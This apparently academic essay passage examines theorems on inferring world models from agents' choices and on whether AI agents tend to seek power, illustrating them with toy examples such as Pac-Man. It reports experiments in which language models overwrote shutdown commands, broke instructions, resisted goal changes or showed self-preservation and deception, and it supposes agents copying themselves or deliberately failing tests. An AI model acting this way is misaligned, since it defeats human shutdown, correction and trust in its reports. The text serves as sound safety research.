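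The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

The agent's choices between the two parts of an either-or goal reveal the probabilities. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 70% of the time. We tell it to press the button ten times and give it two ways to succeed. It can first turn on a blue light, in which case the door must open at most k times, or a red light, in which case the door must open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the light that goes with the more likely outcome.

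| k | Chance of success with blue | Chance of success with red | Optimal robot | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue | Blue |

An optimal robot switches to blue at k = 7, so an observer who has never seen the door can estimate that it opens 7/10 of the time. The robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is off by at most 0.1. With more presses, the share of times the door opens varies less, and the estimate improves.

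If we repeat this for every state, action and possible next state, we get a complete model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the bound unchanged. Each press adds two to the depth of the goal, because the robot has to get back to the button and then see the result, and the light adds one. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 presses. For P = 0.5, the bound gives

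| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 5,001 (2,500 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.032 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must know a lot about its environment if it maintains that rate for very deep goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error can be up to 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this standard.

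Savage's theorem also attributes beliefs to an agent, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to a random policy, which requires no knowledge. Their theorem recovers the actual probabilities because it measures success in the actual environment. If we instead require the agent to do nearly as well as possible by its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, true or false. This version again requires some consistency, because the agent's choices must nearly fit one set of beliefs.

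### Agents that fail completely at some goals

The bound is useless for an agent that does well on most goals but always fails at one achievable goal, because its failure rate is then 1 and the formula divides by zero.

Richens and colleagues tested whether their approach still works for such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At every amount of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a fairly low average error when the agents had enough training:

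| Depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least trained agents. We would expect this if those agents had inaccurate beliefs, since with more precise questions we would only recover the same mistakes more precisely.

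The experiment is weak evidence about learned policies in general, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. It shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices if the agent has one, but not that an agent trained without a model would acquire one. The agents' choices were also consistent with their models. They always chose the best plan according to those models, and broke the regret bound because the models were wrong. It might be much harder to recover a model from a policy that is inconsistent in places, as KataGo's was.

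An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. To open a door at the next step, it only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, we can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its policy. The agent might be in an environment where all actions have the same effects, so that every choice is optimal.

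### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An earlier theorem keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. Suppose an agent forecasts rain from a barometer, and someone then sets the barometer by hand. The agent should now ignore the reading, because the barometer doesn't cause the weather. An agent that knew only how often low readings and rain occur together could not work this out.

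Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this holds generally. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, an agent's optimal policies under a large enough set of such changes determine the causal relations between all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, we can recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the agent's regret, which is the difference in expected utility between the best policy and its own. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find a policy with low regret.

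This theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as forecasting or classifying images. The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their environment, but it recovers less about causes. It gives the probability of each next state, from which we usually can't work out whether one part of that state causes another. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

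### From worst-case to average regret

A bound on average regret is much easier to check than one that must hold for every goal, because we can estimate average regret from a sample of tasks. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves "selection theorems", which use how well an agent performs to derive what it must represent. His theorems use average regret and allow agents that choose partly at random.

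The proofs treat each either-or goal as a bet on one of two outcomes. If the likelier outcome has a chance of ½ + m, and the agent bets on the other one with probability w, then its regret as a share of the best result is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For example, if the likelier outcome has a 75% chance and the agent's regret is 0.1, it makes the wrong bet 15% of the time. If the likelier outcome has a 51% chance, even an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret shows that an agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but not that it can tell which of two almost equally likely outcomes is likelier.

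Nayebi uses this to bound the average error in the recovered probabilities. With 2,500 attempts at each transition and an average regret of 0.1, the leading terms of the bound come to about 0.17, compared with 0.011 for an agent whose regret is at most 0.1 on every goal. More attempts can't bring the bound below 0.1. A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because an agent can have an average regret of about 0.1 by being completely wrong about a tenth of the transitions, and asking it about those transitions more often won't improve its answers. A limit on average regret therefore allows consistent failures in particular situations, while the worst-case bound rules out complete failure at any goal it covers.

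Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. We can learn from simple bets which outcome such an agent should expect, but not how probable it is, because the agent makes the same bet whether the outcome has a 60% or a 90% chance. To find the probability, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and a lottery with a known chance of winning, much as we found the value of a holiday in Bangkok. With K different lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

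These agents also need memory. Suppose a door opens 75% of the time if a robot saw a guard unlock it earlier, and 25% of the time otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. The door looks the same in both. A robot that doesn't remember the guard has to bet the same way each time, so its average regret is one third however it bets. It can achieve lower regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

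Nayebi suggests that agents doing well under shifting conditions will have persistent internal variables that resemble some functions of emotion. The theorem behind this shows only that an agent's memory must register a change in conditions when the change reverses the best bet, which a single stored number could do.

### What the theorems require

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, if δ is below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would then tell us nothing. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for random agents is 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.013 with 2,500. The extension makes the result more relevant to language models, which usually sample their answers.

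Cifuentes also drops the assumption of full observation, but the goals still refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then acts at random until it has made enough attempts. This works only because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes says that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying state.

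The agent doesn't need to be competent on every goal, because the proofs use only a small share of them. Cifuentes shows that for deterministic agents with δ below ½, either-or goals with two sequences are enough. For example, we could give the robot at the door the goal that the door either opens five times in a row or stays shut once. An optimal robot would go for the second option. If we changed that option to "stays shut twice in a row", it would go for the first. From these two choices, we can infer that the door opens between 65% and 76% of the time.

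Even so, the number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, which give 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per combination, finding each switching point takes about five either-or goals, so we would need about 10,000 goals in total. A computer with 100 on/off settings has about 10³⁰ states, so we could never test them all this way.

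The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other also fails for many real tasks. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get the file back to repeat the deletion. The theorem doesn't cover such irreversible actions, whose consequences are often the ones we most want the agent to know.

### Knowledge is not a goal

We can use these theorems to infer what an agent has learned about the world, but not which goals it will pursue without instructions. Richens and colleagues' procedure starts from goals that we give the agent and infers a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from a model of the environment and infers the agent's goals.

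Suppose two office agents carry out every instruction equally well, but when nobody gives them anything to do, one waits and the other copies itself to a second server. Both satisfy the same regret bound, and we would recover the same world model from each. We might learn from the model whether the agents know how to copy themselves, which would help us judge what they could do. To learn whether they will, we would have to observe them without instructions or have some other evidence about their goals.

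Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that a policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The procedure can also underestimate what an agent knows, for instance if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly or deliberately fails some tests. Richens and colleagues still think the procedure could be useful for safety, because people could use a model recovered from a capable agent to check its plans in domains they don't understand well.

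### Learners that no efficient strategy can exploit for ever

We can relax the consistency conditions on beliefs in a similar way. Probability theory requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth, but some take too long to work out. For example, an agent that can't calculate a particular remote binary digit of π might reasonably give 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each.

Logical induction, a theory developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats an agent's probabilities as prices that the agent keeps updating. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices may still break the laws of probability at any given time, and a trader may make a limited profit from the mistake. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory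 puts no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a particular task.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a similar standard for choices. In each round, an agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, which can include every strategy that a computer can run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

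1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of x, which varies, or a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis and must eventually estimate a reward of at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, more than promised, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for promises even closer to 0.5. In the long run, the agent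 therefore estimates at least the larger of x and 0.5. By the first condition it must also earn that much on average, so it must take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, with ever rarer exceptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option in each round guarantees some reward, and an agent that meets their standard can efficiently identify the option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. They interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money. Unlike the money-pump arguments, their standard doesn't require the agent to have transitive or complete preferences. It is an open question whether a modified version of the standard would also imply consistent beliefs, as logical induction does.

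The standard doesn't require the agent to minimise regret, meaning the shortfall between its rewards and what the other options would have given. Suppose an agent can take a sure ½, or a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the sure ½ in this situation and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the ½ misses the 1 in the box, and one that takes the box gets 0 instead of ½, so either way it gets ½ less than the other option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the ½ nearly every time. They argue that minimising regret can require an agent to choose at random, and even to get less reward than it could have.

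They also show how to build such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control by promising a reward, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward its recommendation earns, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis gets a small allowance, which lets it try again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

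We can predict little about any particular choice from these guarantees. They apply only in the long run, so an agent can choose badly for its first million rounds and still meet the standard. They also assume that the agent keeps learning, while a language model with fixed weights can learn only from its context or stored notes. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they may learn to cooperate, but the standard doesn't determine whether they will.

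## Predicting power-seeking without assuming consistency

Some researchers think we can predict, without knowing an agent's goals, whether it will copy itself to another server, because staying switched on, keeping options open and gaining resources help with almost any goal. They call this claim instrumental convergence. The best-known proof of a version of it assumes an agent that chooses perfectly. If the prediction needed that assumption, it would depend on the disputed argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility, and it would be of little use for agents whose choices are sometimes inconsistent.

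### The theorem for optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and V(s) is the total reward it can get by acting optimally from s. γ is the discount factor, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay switched off then has a power of 1/2, while one that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

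There are infinitely many reward functions, so we need a definition of "most". Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list all the versions of it made by swapping rewards between states. They say one action tends to be optimal over another if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second.

Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up affects that average. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 100 states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is being shut down for good. Shutdown is optimal in only 1% of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states, so these agents tend to avoid it.

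An option can give an agent more power without being the best choice for most goals. Suppose a traveller can go to a large station with trains to three cities, or to a small one with faster trains to two of them. The large station gives her more options, but if she is equally likely to be going to each city, the small one is better two thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues describe a similar environment, where the option with more power is optimal only a third of the time.

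### Retargetable decisions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require optimal choices. It treats a decision procedure as a rule that takes some setting, such as a utility for each outcome, and gives the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement of the values turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

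If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new setting twice, then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This is because we can match each setting that favours A with n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match.

In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways, two for each value of death. The table shows how often different kinds of player go right. The satisficer picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3, and the Boltzmann player picks among the three outcomes with β = 1.

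| Value of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann | Always goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The maximiser and the minimiser each go right in four of the six cases. The satisficer favours going right in two and is evenly split in the other four, but it never favours going left. The first four players all go right two-thirds of the time on average because they respond only to the outcomes' values. Each outcome gets every value equally often across the six cases, so these players choose each one a third of the time, and two of the three are on the right. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set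 contains copies of the smaller one. The result covers agents that consider a few random options and take the best.

The minimiser is the perverse planner that we couldn't distinguish from a good one by watching its choices, but we don't need to tell them apart for this prediction. The result doesn't apply to the player that always goes left from habit, because rearranging the values doesn't change what it does. It also wouldn't apply to an agent with Thornley's preferential gaps when the choice is between shorter and longer runs, since changing the values doesn't make the agent favour the longer one.

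### Inconsistent players

A player with cyclic preferences can satisfy the theorem too. The booking program in our earlier example chose flight a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chose a when all three were on offer. Suppose Pac-Man chooses among his three outcomes this way. There are six ways to match the outcomes to the flights, and in four of them a is a fruit, so he goes right.

The same pairwise preferences can have the opposite effect if he plans backwards, working out which fruit he would take after going right and then comparing that fruit with death. In a cycle of three, he prefers each outcome to exactly one of the others. He already prefers the fruit he would take to the other fruit, so he must prefer death to it, and he goes left in every case. He cares about outcomes, but swapping them never changes his first move. The theorem therefore allows intransitive preferences, but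 it requires the agent's choice between left and right to respond to the outcomes in the right way.

Random errors can also weaken the tendency. The Boltzmann player in the table chooses among outcomes. If it instead chooses between left and right, valuing each direction by the best outcome it leads to, it goes right 58% of the time on average at β = 0.1 and only 50% at β = 0. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A language model samples one token at a time, so we can't assume that its randomness is like choosing a destination at random.

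An agent may also respond to outcomes only when the difference between them is large. Suppose Pac-Man goes left from habit unless the better fruit is worth at least 8 points more than death. He then goes right in only two of the six cases. Many language models behave somewhat like this, choosing by position unless the options differ greatly in value.

We therefore need to know how a locally incoherent agent chooses in the situations that concern us, such as shutdown. A coding agent might plan its work carefully but stop out of habit whenever a user presses the stop button, without considering what it will lose. The theorem gives us no reason to expect this agent to resist shutdown. Another agent might work by habit but weigh the consequences when somebody tries to stop it. Both could get the same score on a general test of consistency.

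### From counting to prediction

Even for an agent that satisfies the theorem, a count over six assignments is not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others and usually try to specify good ones. If developers nearly always choose a reward that makes shutdown on request the best outcome, it doesn't matter that most rearrangements of that reward would make shutdown a bad one. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

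The count also depends on which outcomes we treat as different. If a utility-maximising Pac-Man could choose between four places to die, and cared which, it would go right in only a third of the cases. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot rewards the actions themselves. For such functions, the same counting argument can imply that death is the more likely outcome. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that four of the agent's five possible actions at the start of another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, would kill it. If the agent's utility depends only on its first action, a maximiser chooses a fatal one in four fifths of the cases. They consider agents of this kind less worrying, but also less useful, because people usually want an AI system to achieve a result.

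In a trained system, the training process has to be retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever reward we choose for items outside it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough to find items throughout the level, so changing their rewards changes where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, and conclude that advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power. They describe this conclusion as speculative. It depends on different rewards giving the network different goals, and they note that a network trained with a reward may not pursue that reward in new situations.

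### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that many arguments for instrumental convergence confuse what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

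Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He independently assigns a random value, with the same average, to every complete way the world might turn out. In a one-off decision, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is switching itself off.

If there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow shows that when the random values follow a normal distribution, the agent favours acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act varies in proportion to

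√( p₁² + p₂² + … )

where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for a gamble between four equally likely ones. The certain act's utility varies more, so it is more likely to be the highest, and also the lowest. This bias may work against some of the behaviour that people worry about. For example, an agent that makes itself more intelligent may not be able to foresee what it will then decide to do.

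Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, in line with the theorems. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires are random, the first prize has only a 10% chance of being the one it wants most, so the agent will probably wait. But this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can play Russian roulette up to five times, or stop before any round and stay alive. Five of its six possible plans begin with playing, so if it is equally likely to choose any plan, it will probably play at least once.

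The even odds in Gallow's first result depend on assuming that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. An agent trained to complete tasks would probably value a world with 101 completed tasks about as much as one with 100, or slightly more. Resources that help with many tasks would then improve many of the agent's possible futures, which could make it much more likely to seek those resources. Training it to follow instructions could have the opposite effect. Gallow accepts random desires only for the sake of argument, and concludes that we need evidence about what future systems will want.

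Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but he doubts that it will help us predict much. We often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A laboratory might be more useful than a newspaper to one agent and less useful to another. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Even then, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States, for example, seek power but may still care somewhat about people in other states.

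### Keeping the same goals

The third bias Gallow describes is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves it only one. If we draw the values of all three outcomes independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time, as often as going right is best for Pac-Man.

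In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement. One might object that the agent still had the goal when it decided to give it up, and that keeping the goal was the best way to achieve it.

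A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argues that AI systems may preserve their goals whether or not rationality requires it, because people will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can keep that goal and make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or change its goal to staples and make twenty staples a day instead. If it judges every day by its present values, keeping its goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 0. If it judges each day by the values it will have on that day, keeping its goal is still worth 100, but changing it is worth 200.

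Both agents maximise a sum consistently, so consistency alone doesn't tell us whether an agent will resist a change to its goals. We also need to know how it values a future in which its goals are different. An agent could have moral reasons to keep its goals, for instance if it thought its new ones would lead it to do something wrong. Southan replies that the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on such reasons, because it doesn't assume that moral facts exist.

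### Tests on trained agents

Experiments on language models usually measure power-seeking indirectly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This shows that training doesn't reliably produce a habit of stopping, but a model might overwrite the command because it is used to finishing tasks, without valuing its survival.

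More recent tests have found fairly low rates:

| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Instrumental Choices* (May 2026) | Tasks in a computer terminal | 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1% |
| *SysAdmin* (July 2026) | Managing a simulated Linux system | 0% to about 5%, depending on the model |

In the first test, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) counted cases in which an agent broke its instructions to do something more useful for certain goals. It varied whether the forbidden act was useful, whether the agent had permission, whether anyone was monitoring it, and whether it had an honest way to succeed. These comparisons are more informative for our question than the overall rate. If an agent breaks the rule only when doing so helps, its behaviour depends on the outcome. A similar rate in every condition would suggest a habit or random error.

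For the second test, Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, corrected their estimates using human judgements. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to missed cases. Resistance to goal changes and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose) were both more pronounced than power-seeking. An agent may therefore try to keep its goals without trying to gain resources, and a single score for "power-seeking" would hide the difference.

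In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan and Tanwisuth (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at many points during its training. Its developers first trained it on example answers and later used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Before reinforcement learning, 25.0% of the model's responses showed behaviour such as self-preservation or deception. The rate rose to 46.1% near step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. The judges who scored the responses agreed only moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain, but statistical tests supported the overall fall.

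This is evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always makes a model seek power more. It doesn't contradict the theorem about retargetable procedures, because the theorem compares different reward functions under the same training process, while Alparslan and Tanwisuth compared different amounts of training. To test the theorem's prediction more directly, we could give the same agent many tasks, swap the values of the outcomes between them, and check how often its choice about shutdown changes. An agent that stopped on request under every assignment would be like the Pac-Man that always goes left, at least in the situations we tested.
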